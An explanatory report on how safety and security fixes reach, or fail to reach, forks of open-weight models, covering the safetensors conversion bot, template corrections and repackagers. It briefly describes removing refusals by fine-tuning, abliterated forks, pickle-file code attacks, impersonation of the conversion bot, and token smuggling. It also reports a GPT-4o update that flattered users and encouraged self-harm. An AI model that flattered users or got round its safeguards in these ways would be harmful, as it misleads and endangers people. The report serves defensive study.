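# How safety fixes reach, or fail to reach, the forks of open-weight AI models

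## Open-weight models, their forks and who controls them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. A person who has the weights and a few small configuration files needs nothing more from the developer to run the model. Alibaba's Qwen models, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. OpenAI ran GPT-4o, which was not open-weight, on its own servers and let people use it through an app or a programming interface.

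Many people who download a model change it. They retrain it for a language or a trade, compress it to fit on a laptop, or blend it with another model, and then upload the result. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, whose site stores models in repositories (folders of files controlled by one account). The company counted 13 million users in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). A separately kept copy or derivative of an open-weight model is called a fork, a term borrowed from software development. A base model, its forks and any forks of those forks make up a model family. The model a fork came from is upstream of it, and whatever people build from the fork is downstream.

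Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded if it later finds a fault. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version without users having to do anything. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when the paper was written. Even if OpenAI deleted its repository, every downloaded copy would still run.

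According to the same paper, the developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, check who they are and cut off anyone who breaks the usage rules. It can ship a content filter with the weights, but users can trivially turn it off. Further training can remove the refusals that the developer trained in, and the makers of thousands of text models have done this. The developer's remaining options are fairly modest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends withdrawing a hazardous model and releasing a safer one in its place. Closing the download page slows the spread, and a good replacement makes the old model obsolete sooner, but neither step changes the copies people already have.

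### Kinds of fork

A fine-tune is made by training the published weights further, for example on Portuguese contracts, and saving the whole altered set. An adapter comes from the same sort of training but contains only the changes, in a small file that a user can attach to the base model and later remove. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, perhaps four bits instead of sixteen, so that the model runs on a smaller machine with some loss of fidelity. Merging combines two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. A plain copy is the same files under another account's name.

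Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped model families on Hugging Face and found that merges were considerably rarer than fine-tunes, adapters and quantized versions. They also found that adapters and quantized versions were far less likely than fine-tunes to have forks of their own.

### Why a fix stays upstream

Take an invented family. A company publishes a model named Heron, and a law firm fine-tunes it on contracts. Write *base* for Heron's list of weights and *d* for the list of changes that the firm's training made, one number per weight. Then

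fork = base + d

with the addition running weight by weight. If some weight in Heron is 0.50 and the firm's training pushed it up by 0.10, the firm's file contains 0.60. It contains no reference to Heron's 0.50. The only link between the two models is a line of description on the firm's web page.

Some months later the company learns that Heron explains how to forge prescriptions if the request comes as a poem. It trains the fault away and publishes base + s, where *s* is the list of safety changes. For the weight above, let s be −0.20, so the new Heron has 0.30. The firm's file still has 0.60. For the fix to reach the fork, somebody has to make

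base + d + s

which for this weight means writing 0.40.

Anyone with the old Heron, the new Heron and the fork can do that sum: subtract the old from the new to get s, then add s to the fork. The sum always comes out. Whether the resulting model refuses the poem is another matter. Let h(w) be the share of such poems that a model with weights w answers in full. The company has measured h(base) and h(base + s). The firm wants to know h(base + d + s), and

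h(base + d + s) = h(base + d) + [h(base + s) − h(base)] + i

where *i* is whatever is left over. If i were zero, the fix would do for the fork exactly what it did for Heron. Suppose Heron fell from 40% to 2% and the unpatched fork stands at 45%. With i at zero, the patched fork would stand at 7%. It might stand at 30%. Nothing forces i to be zero, because a neural network's output is not a sum of separate contributions from each weight, so the effect of lowering one weight by 0.20 depends on where d has moved all the others. The only way to learn i is to run the patched fork and count. The firm also has to check that s has not spoiled the contract work, or produced over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests.

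The firm could instead start from the new Heron and repeat the contract training. This yields base + s + d′, where d′ differs somewhat from d because the training began from different weights. It takes another training run and is possible only if the firm kept its data. Retraining can also weaken the fix. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on entirely benign data brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as published.

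The algebra differs for other kinds of fork. In a plain copy, d is zero, so the owner only needs to replace the file. The owner of a quantized version can repeat the conversion on the new Heron, which takes little computing, but rounding can erase a small s. For example, if the permitted values are 0.25 apart, 0.50 and 0.55 both become 0.50. A merge that averages two forks gives base + ½d₁ + ½d₂, and if only one of those forks adopts the fix, redoing the merge adds only ½s. An adapter's owner publishes only d, and the user downloads the base separately, so a user who downloads the corrected base gets base + s + d without the adapter's owner doing anything. This works only if the company put the new weights where the old ones were. If it published them under a new name, the adapter's instructions still point to the old Heron. In either case, nobody has tested the adapter with the new weights.

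### Four forms of safety fix

The UK AI Security Institute groups safeguards by whether they are in the model, in the scaffolding around it, or in the procedures for releasing it. For forks, it is more useful to group fixes by what the fork's owner has to do to get them.

The lightest kind of fix changes a file but not the values of the weights. The developer might correct the chat template, a small text file that specifies how a conversation is formatted before the model reads it, or save the same weights in a format that is safer to open. The fork's owner then accepts an edit or copies a file across. Because d doesn't change, the owner can usually judge the fix by reading it or by checking that the numbers in the new and old files match.

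Forks with retrained weights are at the other extreme, which is the base + s case above. The owner must either add s and test the result or redo the fork's own training on top of the new base. Both options require computing power and test prompts, and the owner has to accept that the fork may get worse at the task people downloaded it for.

A middle option is for the developer to ship s by itself as a small adapter. The owner can attach it, test the model, and remove the adapter if it does harm. This saves a lot of downloading and makes the decision reversible, but it does not address the leftover term i.

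Filters outside the model require no work from the fork's owner. They check the text going in and coming out, so the same filter can work with Heron, the law firm's fork or a four-bit copy of it. Several developers publish such companion models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. The deployer, meaning whoever runs the model in a product or service, must install the filter and leave it on. The UK AI Security Institute concedes that disabling a filter is trivial, but still rates filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for people building products. That seems right for the forks discussed here, since the law firm is not trying to forge prescriptions and a filter protects it from a fault it doesn't know about.

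### Who can decide

Five parties have some say over whether a fork takes up a fix:

- The repository owner, the account that can change the fork's files, can apply a fix, ignore it or reverse it later. The owner has no hold over people who downloaded the fork last month.
- The original developer owns its own repository and can correct or withdraw what is in it. Over the forks it has whatever its licence gives it, and otherwise it can only offer a fix like anyone else.
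- The host can hide, restrict or delete a repository and can make rules for what it will carry. That power ends at its own servers.
- The deployer chooses which model to run, in which version and behind which filters. It can patch a private copy without anybody's permission, and it can also go on running the faulty one.
- A regulator can attach legal duties to publishing, modifying or deploying a model, within its own territory and against people it can find.

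All of this is formal authority, meaning power to decide that rests on account permissions, a licence, a host's rules or law. The pull request is the clearest example. Anyone may use one to propose a change to a repository, but the change takes effect only if the repository's owner accepts it. If Heron's developer sends the law firm a pull request with a corrected template, the firm decides whether to accept it, even though the developer built the model.

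A repackager can influence forks through its reputation, without formal authority. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantized builds of other developers' models and builds prepared for fine-tuning. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth has no authority over Qwen, and nobody has to start from its builds, but people do, presumably because earlier builds worked. When a repackager like Unsloth corrects its copies, the models that others then build from them include the correction.

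Someone can have one kind of influence without the other. Heron's developer may have a licence clause but not know that the law firm exists, while a volunteer with a good reputation and no rights may get the firm to switch files in an afternoon.

### How many forks, and how anyone knows

Laufer and colleagues studied a snapshot of all 1.86 million models then listed publicly on Hugging Face. They traced family links through tags in the repositories' metadata. A fine-tune's metadata can include a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name, and similar tags mark adapters, quantized versions and merges. Forks with no recorded link are missing from the family tree, which Laufer and colleagues count among the limits of their study. Developers who want to notify the owners of forks face the same limit, since the tags are the obvious source for a list of forks. Inferring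 a model's ancestry from its weights is possible but does not yet scale to an entire hosting platform.

The study recorded 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, making a family of 147 models in five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had forks of their own, and the remaining 128 models all descend from those two. If IBM issued a fix and persuaded the owner of every direct fork to adopt it, the fix would reach 18 of the 146 forks. Whether it reached the other 128 would depend on what people downstream of those two fine-tunes chose to do.

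Granite is a small family, and some families run to nearly 40 generations, but most chains are short. The study counts 191,072 parent-and-child links between fine-tunes and their bases and 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child, so roughly one fine-tune in five is a fine-tune of a fine-tune. For those models, the person best placed to pass on a fix is someone other than the original developer.

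Many models are poorly documented. Only 67.04% of the models had a model card, the page on which an uploader describes a model, and the median card was about 238 words long. Most of the missing cards belong to models with no recorded relatives, but within families nearly every model has a card, though sometimes one of only a few characters. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. A user who wants to know whether a fork includes a recent fix will often find nothing on its card that helps.

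Public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*. The Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes puts Qwen's derivatives alone at 151,448, with 180 to 210 more each day. At that rate, if a fix took two weeks to prepare, over 2,500 new forks of many different Qwen models would appear in the meantime.

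Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen family has more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure. The two companies may be counting different things, or Alibaba may include untagged forks or forks hosted elsewhere. Whatever the reason, if the higher figure is roughly right, a developer who used Hugging Face's records to spread a fix would miss about half the family.

### What software forks suggest

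Programmers have dealt with forks for much longer than AI developers have, and there is decent evidence on how often fixes cross between software forks. *PaReco* (Ramkisoen, Businge and colleagues, 2022) studied 182 pairs of software projects, each an original and a fork that had diverged while both stayed in active use. The study's tool collected bug fixes merged in one project after the two stopped synchronising, then checked the matching file in the other. It recorded a missed fix if that file still had the faulty lines. Where the file had the corrected lines, someone had either copied the fix or solved the same problem independently. Some files had both faulty and corrected lines.

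The tool checked whether forks had 7,381 fixes made in the original projects. Most of the fixes were irrelevant to the fork, touched files the fork no longer had, or involved programming languages the tool could not read. Of the 2,111 that clearly applied, the forks had about half (1,062), lacked 957 and had 92 in part. Counting both directions, the study examined 8,323 fixes and found 1,008 missed and 1,116 duplicated. The fixes that a project lacked, wholly or partly, had been available for 52 weeks on average. In 89% of the pairs, the two projects had no maintainers in common, which helps explain the delay, since the maintainers who knew about a fix could not apply it to the other project.

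These figures warrant a little caution. A hand check of 276 fixes put the tool's precision at 91% and its recall at 80%, but Ramkisoen and colleagues left out the largest and messiest fixes, about a fifth of the total, because a human could not classify them with confidence either. The pattern has persisted, however. *MOVis* (Delgado Cervantes, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) describes thousands of missed fixes across real projects and offers a tool that shows the faulty and corrected code side by side, so that a maintainer can see what needs adapting.

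That tool makes sense because code is readable. In one example from the 2022 study, the firmware project QMK corrected a single line, which computes where a region of memory ends, and merged the fix on 20 April 2021. A fork still had the old line on 16 July. A programmer comparing the two versions can tell that the fork has the fault, what the new line does and whether anything nearby depends on the old one. If the fork's maintainer had also rewritten that line, the standard tools for combining changes would have stopped and flagged a conflict.

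None of this applies to s. The difference between the old Heron and the new one is a list of billions of small numbers, and no single number corresponds to "refuse the poem". A reviewer cannot tell by looking whether s contains the intended fix, a mistake, or something malicious. Adding s to d also raises no conflict warning, even though both may change nearly all the same weights. The fork's owner therefore has to test the updated fork on the harmful requests, on harmless requests that resemble them, and on the fork's own tasks, and compare all three sets of results with those from before the update.

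The company's tests on Heron are no substitute. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a safety evaluation of a base model is little guide to the safety of its derivatives. They cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. They also use the point to argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, a much larger claim that many developers of open models reject. The narrower point holds either way. If a small amount of further training can remove a safeguard, a test done before that training can't establish that the resulting model is safe.

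Someone has to test each fork. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because the models differ in architecture and new ones arrive all the time. Software forks miss nearly half of the applicable fixes, even though a maintainer can check a fix by reading it. Model forks are unlikely to do better, because their fixes come as retrained weights, which have to be tested. The developer who made the fix does not know about most of the forks, and a fork's owner may lack both the test prompts and the budget to run them.

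## Hugging Face's conversion bot: one security fix offered to 35,000 repositories

For years, the usual way to save a model in Python was pickle, the language's built-in tool for writing objects to disk. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, relied on it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out as it opens the file, and anyone can add more. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) prints the contents of a model file with an added command that deletes everything on the victim's machine when the model is loaded. *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, mentions a similar case at ByteDance, where an intern attacked training on a large cluster by hiding code in saved models.

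Hugging Face published a replacement format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header. The header lists the name and number type of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights, so there is nowhere to put a command. This also means developers can't store a model's code or design in the same file. Safetensors files load faster too, which some users cared about more than the security. EleutherAI was one of the organisations involved in an outside audit of the format in 2023, and its *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* set out a plan to make safetensors the default in stages.

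Converting a fork to safetensors doesn't change its weights, so the owner doesn't have to retrain anything, measure a leftover term or worry about new over-refusal. That made conversion a good candidate for a fix that owners would accept simply because someone offered it.

### Anyone can ask, and the owner decides

Hugging Face built a web page that does the conversion. A visitor enters the name of any public repository, even one they don't own. The converter reads the PyTorch file, writes the same numbers into a new file, model.safetensors, and opens a pull request to add that file to the repository. Since March 2023 the requests have come from a dedicated account, SFconvertbot. Before that, they came from the account of whoever had asked for the conversion. In each request, Hugging Face told the owner that the new file was equivalent to the old one, that nobody could put arbitrary code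 into it and that it would load much faster. The owner could accept the request, close it or do nothing.

Most owners did nothing. Casey and colleagues, at the University of Notre Dame, gathered the converter's requests from a public log and the bot's activity page, and found 43,596 requests across 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests, somebody had closed about 2.6% without accepting them, and 83.5% were still open. By comparison, the software forks in the previous section had about half of the fixes that applied to them, even though those fixes often took more work than pressing a button to accept a request.

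Acceptance rose from 12.7% of requests in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, but the 2024 rate is based on only roughly 3,000 requests. The overall rate of 13.9% implies that about one request in fifteen dates from 2024, leaving aside the last weeks of 2022, when the tool was new. The study does not establish whether the 2024 requests went to the same kind of repository as the earlier ones, so the increase may not mean that maintainers became more willing to accept them.

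Owners who accepted the conversion rarely deleted the old pickle file. In a separate sample of older repositories, 98.7% of those that had used the converter still had both files. Casey and colleagues advise deleting the pickle file, since somebody may load it by mistake. They also point out that an owner may later update the weights in one file and forget the other, leaving two different models in the same repository. An owner could therefore accept a safety fine-tune, save it only to the pickle file, and leave everyone whose software loads safetensors by default running the unfixed weights.

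### Mistrust or neglect

Casey and colleagues take the many open requests as a sign that developers may not trust the tool or the format. To understand owners' reasons, they examined the 27 requests that had at least two comments written by people. The commenters mostly wanted to check the converted file before accepting it, and some had good reason to. One converted file was corrupted and crashed on loading. Another produced the output of the ordinary model instead of the refined one. A Hugging Face team discussed automating the check and confirmed that the tool tested inference but did not compare hidden states, the values a model computes on the way to its answer. On Hugging Face's discussion board for the converter, users complained that conversion had changed the output of a Llama 2 model and that one request was missing weights.

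Some owners did mistrust the bot, with some reason, but that is weak evidence about the other 43,000 requests. The 27 make up 0.06% of the total, and anyone who commented had noticed the request. An owner who had looked at the file and distrusted it could have closed the request, yet closures were rare even compared with acceptances. This isn't decisive, because a wary owner could also leave a request open without consequence. But the bot sent requests to any public repository that a stranger named, presumably including many whose uploaders had long since stopped checking them.

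Even an attentive owner had little to gain from the conversion. People who make a pickle file already know whether it contains anything malicious, so the danger falls on strangers who download it. One developer in the discussions said that safetensors was useful more for its loading speed than for its security. In another thread, a Hugging Face developer had to explain to a critic what an attacker could do to everyone using a company's models after stealing the login of someone who could change the files.

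The study contains a partial test of the neglect explanation, though Casey and colleagues do not use it as one. Their sample of older repositories consists of 1,032 that predate safetensors and whose owners were still active, having changed something in 2024. Close to 400 of them, or 39%, had accepted the converter's file, nearly three times the acceptance rate across all requests. We would expect this difference if most of the other owners were absent.

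The comparison is biased toward the neglect explanation because accepting the bot's request counts as a change, so a repository could enter the sample just by accepting in 2024. The converter made 131 conversions in the sample on a single day, 27 March 2024, which looks more like a few account holders clearing a backlog than a hundred separate decisions. A fair test would compare the acceptance rate among owners who changed something else after the request arrived with the rate among all owners. Until someone runs that test, neglect seems the better explanation for most of the open requests, and mistrust for a minority.

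Requests made by Hugging Face's own staff succeeded 93% of the time. Casey and colleagues conclude that the company's employees trust the tool and outsiders don't, but the high rate may owe as much to staff being able to accept their own requests. Six days after the first release of safetensors, one person added the new files to the repositories of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older and widely used language models. That person had written code for safetensors and belonged to both of the organisations that owned the repositories. The study does not separate staff requests to repositories that staff controlled from staff requests to other repositories, so the 93% figure can't show how much an affiliation with Hugging Face persuades an independent owner.

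### What happens when owners trust the sender

*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published by the AI security firm HiddenLayer on 21 February 2024, showed that an outsider could impersonate the bot and propose changes to any repository on the site. An attacker could also tamper with models that other people had submitted for conversion. HiddenLayer says that it stopped once it had confirmed the weakness, did not take the bot's credentials and told Hugging Face before publishing. It identified no altered models, but asked whether someone else had already exploited the weakness.

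Google and Microsoft had both accepted files from the bot. For one image model, with 3.8 million downloads in the preceding month, Google had accepted the bot's request and turned down another request that would have edited the README, the text file describing the model. New weights can't be judged by reading them, as a README edit can, so whoever accepted the bot's file was relying on the bot's name or on a test not recorded in the repository. HiddenLayer looked at twenty of the two companies' most downloaded models and found that those with a file from the bot had over 16 million downloads in a month.

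HiddenLayer writes that owners widely accepted the bot's changes without dispute, yet 83.5% of the changes were still open. Both can be right, because most owners never responded, and those who did accepted about five changes for every one they closed. The bot had a strong informal reputation among the people who were paying attention, and anyone who took over its account would have gained that reputation too. An owner's formal right to refuse a change offers little protection if the owner approves whatever comes from a familiar name.

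An owner can verify a format conversion without trusting whoever sent it. The old and new files should contain the same numbers, so a program can compare them weight by weight. A safety fine-tune is supposed to change the numbers, so owners can't check it this way and will rely much more on the sender's reputation when they accept one.

Hugging Face seems not to have published an account of what it fixed. Casey and colleagues guess that the burst of conversions on 27 March, five weeks after the disclosure, followed the release of a corrected converter, but they found no concrete evidence for this. The company kept the bot. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions from it in early 2024, and its Hugging Face account page, *Safetensors convertbot*, later showed 51,307.

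### New defaults in the software that loads models

Hugging Face could also reach users through Transformers, a library it maintains that many people use to download, run and fine-tune models. It could change the library without asking any repository owner.

Hugging Face first changed how its Transformers library saves models. *Safetensors serialization by default* (Debut, 2023) made safetensors the default format on 31 October 2023, and users got the change in version 4.35.0. From then on, anyone who fine-tuned a model in Transformers and saved the result got a safetensors file unless they chose another format. A new fork would be saved in the safe format even if the parent repository kept its old pickle file, because the tool set the format. In January 2026 Hugging Face released *Transformers v5*, which removed the option to choose another format. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026)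 describes how this broke LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning program, which could no longer export models to Hugging Face because it still passed that option.

Hugging Face also changed how its Transformers library loads models. According to *Loading models*, the library uses the safetensors file whenever a repository has one, so the pickle files that owners left behind do less harm. Under a change called *Make using safetensors files automated*, if a user asked for safetensors and the repository had none, the library would look for an open pull request containing one and load that. If there was no such pull request, it would ask the converter to make one, wait for it, and use the result. Hugging Face's *Release v4.39.0* lists both the addition of automatic conversion whenever the file is missing and the reversal of that change. Automatic conversion was nevertheless running by version 4.41.2,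 since Hugging Face's *Releases* page describes a fix to stop it from starting when a user had asked for local files only.

This changes what the 83.5% means, because a request that an owner ignored could still deliver the safe file to users. The acceptance figures therefore understate how far the fix reached. It also means that the bot sent some requests only because somebody had loaded an old model, not because anyone wanted the owner to act.

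The arrangement was obviously vulnerable to anyone who controlled the bot's account. Transformers checked that this account had opened the request, as a precaution against impostors, but the check took the place of the approval normally needed from the owner.

PyTorch made the old pickle files safer to load. Its loading function had long offered a restricted mode that users had to switch on, which refuses to import outside code while opening a file and permits only the few operations needed to rebuild plain arrays of numbers. PyTorch began warning of a change in version 2.4, and PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025 that version 2.6 made the restricted mode the default. Files that hold only weights load as before, but loading a whole saved model object fails with an error unless the user approves the extra components by name or turns the protection off.

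PyTorch's change covers more forks than any of the others. It applies to abandoned repositories, plain copies under other names, and files downloaded in 2021 and never republished, whether or not their owners know that safetensors exists. Protection now depends on the deployer, who gets it by upgrading PyTorch and can turn it off by changing one setting. Some deployers upgrade slowly. In 2025, a user was still asking how to backport a later security fix for the loading function to version 2.1.2.

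New defaults could do this because the flaw caused harm when a file was loaded, and a few libraries handle most of the loading. They can't fix a model that explains how to forge prescriptions, because its file loads safely and no PyTorch setting will make the model refuse such requests.

### Who runs safetensors now

On 8 April 2026 Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses shared software projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the project's trademark, code repository and governance. Two Hugging Face maintainers sit on the project's steering committee and still run safetensors day to day. Outsiders can become maintainers through a written procedure.

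It is hard to say how many models use safetensors. Hugging Face calls it the default format for distributing models on its site and says "tens of thousands" use it. That is low for a site with nearly 3 million model repositories, and is probably loose wording. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), a foundation executive calls it a de facto standard. Casey and colleagues found that PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common in 2024, but they studied repositories older than safetensors, and most of today's models are newer than that. Given the defaults in Transformers, safetensors very likely dominates among new language models, though neither organisation gives a percentage.

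Hugging Face is also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch could save models as safetensors. That would cover developers who never use Transformers and still save their models as pickle files.

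## Template and conversion fixes spread by repackagers

A chat model reads a conversation as one long string of text, which software builds using a chat template. The template marks the start and end of each turn and names the speaker (system, user or model). The system turn holds the deployer's standing instructions. After the latest user turn, the template normally adds an opening marker for the model's turn, which prompts the model to reply. Developers train a model on conversations in one particular layout, and OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss models won't work correctly in any layout except its own, Harmony.

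Correcting a template takes no more computing than accepting a file from Hugging Face's conversion bot. But a new template changes the text the model receives, which can change its answers, so a fork's owner can't verify the correction by checking that nothing has changed.

### How a template or a conversion can affect refusals

Developers teach refusals as replies in the model's turn, using the same layout as for other replies, so a fault that stops the model from replying properly can also affect refusals.

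vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a large fault of this sort. vLLM is a widely used program for running models on servers, and the post's author used it to send 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 valid tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program such as a search. Through vLLM it made 218. The main cause was that vLLM did not ask the template for the marker that opens the model's turn. The prompt stopped right after the user's message, and the model often carried on with plain text instead of answering.

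If the user had asked how to forge a prescription, a model that continues the text might write more of the question, or it might write the instructions. The experiment counted tool calls, so it didn't measure how often refusals would fail, but it shows how much one missing marker can change a model's behavior. A template that left out the system turn would be a simpler problem, because the model would never receive any safety rules the deployer had written there.

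Quantization rounds a model's weights, which can change what the model refuses even when the template stays the same. Suppose Heron, the invented model from the first section, receives a borderline request and gives a 52% probability to opening its reply with a refusal and 48% to opening with an answer. If the software always picks the likelier opening, Heron refuses. If rounding changes the probabilities to 49% and 51%, Heron answers instead. The same small shift wouldn't change the outcome for a request that Heron refuses with 99% probability. Rounding can also make refusals more likely and cause over-refusal. In either case, average scores on ordinary tasks may hardly change.

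The effect of rounding depends on which weights are rounded. In its notes on Microsoft's Phi-4, Unsloth (2025) reports that leaving some layers at 16 bits took about 10% more memory than standard 4-bit quantization. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, the resulting model scored nearly as high as Unsloth's 16-bit version and well above the standard 4-bit one. The leaderboard measures ability, though, so a repackager still has to count refusals before and after conversion to see whether they changed.

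### Phi-4: a correction that brought its own fault

Unsloth published its corrections to Phi-4 on 10 January 2025. The model used its end-of-text marker for the start of a text, the end of a reply and padding, which is filler that makes training examples equally long. Unsloth argued that replies should end with the end-of-turn marker instead, because otherwise both markers could appear in the output. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen stray end-of-turn markers in his own experiments and credited Unsloth with the explanation.

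The padding fault affected fine-tuning because training software ignores padding when it scores a model's predictions. If padding and the end of a reply share a marker, the software ignores both, and the model may never learn to stop. Unsloth also found that the template always opened a model's turn, even when the software had not requested one. Unsloth uploaded corrected copies without waiting for Microsoft.

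Microsoft then proposed the changes to its own repository. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, Microsoft employee gugarosa called Unsloth's post really helpful but delayed merging the changes while Microsoft tested whether they reduced the model's capabilities. An outside user asked whether changing the end marker could make the model stop too early or produce incoherent text. The employee replied that Microsoft was testing for that too, because the model had seen the old marker early in its training. Microsoft later merged the changes.

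In a later pull request, Microsoft reports that instead of stopping too early, Phi-4 can give a correct answer and then continue with unrelated text until it reaches the length limit. After "The capital of France is Paris.", the model gives the old end-of-text marker a probability of 72% and the end-of-turn marker 27%. Since the merge, the settings file had listed only the end-of-turn marker as a stop signal, so software continued past the more likely end-of-text marker. Microsoft's proposal would list both again, as the file did when de Rosa first uploaded it. Microsoft reproduced the fault in version 5.13 of Transformers, which dates the pull request to 2026, a year or more after the original correction.

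Unsloth may not have made this mistake. A copy uploaded by tjsw, with Unsloth's name among its tags, lists both stop markers. This is only one copy, but it suggests that Microsoft introduced the error when it applied the advice.

Other people's copies took up the change. kostakoff published a duplicate of Microsoft's repository that lists the single stop marker. In a discussion titled *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the owner of an "abliterated" Phi-4, a fork altered to remove refusals, to adopt the changes Microsoft had adopted. The owner did so but said they hadn't yet verified them. A single request from a stranger was enough, helped by the names of Unsloth and Microsoft, and the owner may have copied the stopping fault along with the fixes.

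Anyone who had downloaded an older Phi-4 needed to download a corrected copy or replace its settings files and tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered pieces that a model reads. People who had already fine-tuned with the faulty padding might also have to train again, because the model could have learned not to stop generating text.

All of Unsloth's Phi-4 corrections concerned output quality. Unsloth supported them with leaderboard scores, a user's multiple-choice test and an ASCII drawing of a house. Neither Unsloth nor Microsoft presented the changes as a way to make the model refuse more harmful requests.

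### gpt-oss: several people correct one template

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, has a more complicated layout called Harmony. It labels the model's output with channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" mostly for tool calls, and "final" for the answer users should see. OpenAI supplied a program, also called Harmony, that builds this layout, but most software used a separate chat template.

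Unsloth announced on 8 August that the *gpt-oss* chat template contained errors, and its *gpt-oss* guide lists them. The template added unwanted line breaks and put backslashes into some tool calls. It also labelled reasoning before a tool call "final" instead of "analysis", and some other templates in circulation omitted the "final" label. Unsloth corrected all of its own uploads.

Unsloth's guide adds that some of its fixes went into OpenAI's official model, and links to one pull request. *Update chat_template.jinja* (Gallouédec, 2025) only moved a pair of line breaks so that they would come after the developer's instructions even when a request included no tools. OpenAI's repository also took a much larger rewrite, *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, credited to Matthew Carrigan. It added 67 lines, removed 133, and stopped the template from repeating old reasoning once the model had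 given its final answer. Gallouédec's edit starts from Carrigan's wording, so the rewrite was probably in place by 9 August. Unsloth may have influenced both changes, but the credits go to other people and don't establish who found each fault first.

The developer's advantage in these disputes comes from knowing the layout used in training, more than from account permissions. A template is correct if it matches that layout, and only the developer knows the layout for certain. On a discussion page in OpenAI's repository, a user complained that the template ended earlier replies with the wrong marker, according to OpenAI's written guide. An OpenAI employee replied that the template was right and the guide was wrong, and offered a correction to the guide. A repackager who compares files carefully may still need the developer to say which one is correct.

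On the OpenAI repository page for the smaller model, a user proposed a further fix to the official template, which would remove "commentary" from the list of permitted channels when a request includes no tools. With this change, the user measured a rise from 1.8% to 36.6% on one set of simple programming-style tasks, and a fall from 99.9% to 93.8% on a test that rewards the model for not acting on irrelevant requests. According to the user, the old template made the model fail silently, and the test counted silence as success. A refusal test that counts empty replies as refusals would have the same weakness, so a broken template could make a model look safer than it is.

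Most of the gpt-oss corrections were about quality. The correction to the channel labels is the most relevant to safety, because OpenAI does not intend the model's reasoning for end users. If the template labels earlier reasoning as "final", the model might repeat the mistake, and an app that displays the "final" channel would then show users the model's raw reasoning. Unsloth presented the correction as an accuracy fix and did not measure such leaks.

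*GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a descendant of Unsloth's template, has a stated security purpose. It adds checks against token smuggling, in which a user types the characters of a marker so that software mistakes part of the message for something else, such as a system instruction. The checks are on by default, but a deployer can turn them off. If they work as described, they are a safety fix delivered through a template.

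Copies of Unsloth's template are also published under other names. AlSamCur123's *OSSFine / chat_template.jinja*, a template for gpt-oss, still has Unsloth's copyright line at the top. But a repackager's template is one more version to keep correct. In *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?*, a user found that Unsloth's templates for the two sizes of gpt-oss produced different text, while OpenAI's two templates matched each other.

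### How much use passes through repackagers

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) has the best data on how many people get their models from someone other than the developer. It uses Hugging Face's own download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. It counts at most one download per user per day and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads, but the remaining models account for 97.6% of all downloads.

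Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, to reduce the effect of software that automatically downloads some old models in huge numbers but never really uses them. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads, 16.4%. It republishes other developers' models in a form suited to LM Studio, a desktop app. Its share was larger than those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts combined (9.6% and 4.6%). Two other accounts that mainly convert models for particular software, comfy and mlx-community, had 5.4% and 2.6%. Together, the three accounts had 24.4% of downloads.

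These shares credit each download to whoever published the copy. For other purposes, Longpre and colleagues credit the developer of the base model, which better shows whose training people depend on. The publisher matters more here because people receive the template included in the publisher's copy. If lmstudio-community corrects a template, everyone who downloads that copy afterwards gets the correction, even if the developer's own file is still wrong. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, since one downloaded file might serve one person or a company's million customers.

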